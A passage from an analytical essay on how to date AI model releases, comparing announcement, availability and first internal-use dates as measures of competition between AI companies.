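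The bond results are harder still to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* took the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper as evidence that markets didn't expect AI to transform the economy soon. The 2026 version argues that investors take that possibility seriously, because bonds wouldn't otherwise respond to AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations for the fall in yields, including lower expected consumption growth and a lower perceived risk of catastrophe, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. With so many possible explanations, the fall in yields can't be used to measure how hard the companies are racing.

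### First internal use

A company can benefit from a model before announcing it by using it to write code or help develop the next model. The date this internal use begins may matter more to a race in capability than the announcement or availability date, but companies rarely publish it.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first held a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Ordinary customers first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. The 63-day gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 therefore leaves out two-fifths of the time when Anthropic's staff had a model of this class and the public didn't.

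The evidence from other models is patchy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before launch as internal use. It suggests that these periods have since shortened, and mentions that outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks. But OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 internally for longer, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seem to have been in internal use before release, and notes that a company can keep a model internal permanently.

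OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released the first Claude, so the companies tied by public dates. To know which had its model first, one would have to compare the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it with how long Anthropic's staff had been using Claude.

Even with full access to a company's records, it might not be obvious which day to choose, because papers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies the term to any model that does important work inside the company, such as AI research, whether or not the public can also use it. Under the first definition, a model's internal deployment ends when the company releases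 it, but under the second it can begin long after release, if staff start using a public model to train its successor. The second definition is more relevant to a race in capability because it marks when a model starts helping its developer move faster.

Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Reasons included that releasing such a model would help competitors (12 interviews) and that computing capacity would be worth more in the company's own research (10). The main reason for releasing models anyway was pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors (10). These were predictions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since put very capable models on sale.

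The length of the internal period matters less if successive models are similar. *Model access for third parties* argues that before Mythos Preview, a delay of several months left the public only slightly behind, because each model was only slightly better than the last. When a new model is a large improvement, the same delay leaves the public much further behind. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and respond to what AI can do.

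Outsiders may get somewhat better information in future, although the regular summaries on internal use that California and New York require are confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally. If companies published only the dates of those reports, researchers could compare the dates across companies without learning secrets about the models.

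### Which date to use

Announcement dates suit questions about competition for attention, such as whether OpenAI tries to overshadow Google's launches. A good test would count how many of OpenAI's announcements fall just before or after Google's and compare that with the number expected by chance. It should leave out dates that a company fixed long in advance, such as Google's annual conference, because those can't be a response to anyone. It should include models that never shipped, since the company still got attention for announcing them.

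Availability dates better measure competition for customers, provided that the same rule applies to every company and that delays requested by governments appear separately. They are also safer as a general measure of the race's intensity, because a company can't have an availability date without a working product. But the gap between a single product's announcement and its availability can exaggerate how long customers wait. Commey treats a wait as over when a user gets any adequate substitute, by whichever route is quickest. A customer who wanted o3 in December 2024 but would have been equally happy with Gemini 2.5 Pro waited 95 days instead of 117, and one who was happy with DeepSeek-R1 waited only 31.

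Measuring competition in capability requires the date each model was first used internally and some measure of what it could do by then. Since that date is usually secret, the best substitute is the earliest day on which outsiders could confirm the ability. The company must have had the ability by that day, though it may have had it for months. For o3's results on ARC-AGI, that day was the announcement date, 20 December 2024, because the ARC Prize Foundation had run the test itself. The announcement date is much more accurate here than the release date, when customers got a different model that scored lower. When a company offers only a promise or an edited video, the release date is safer, because outsiders cannot confirm the ability until then.
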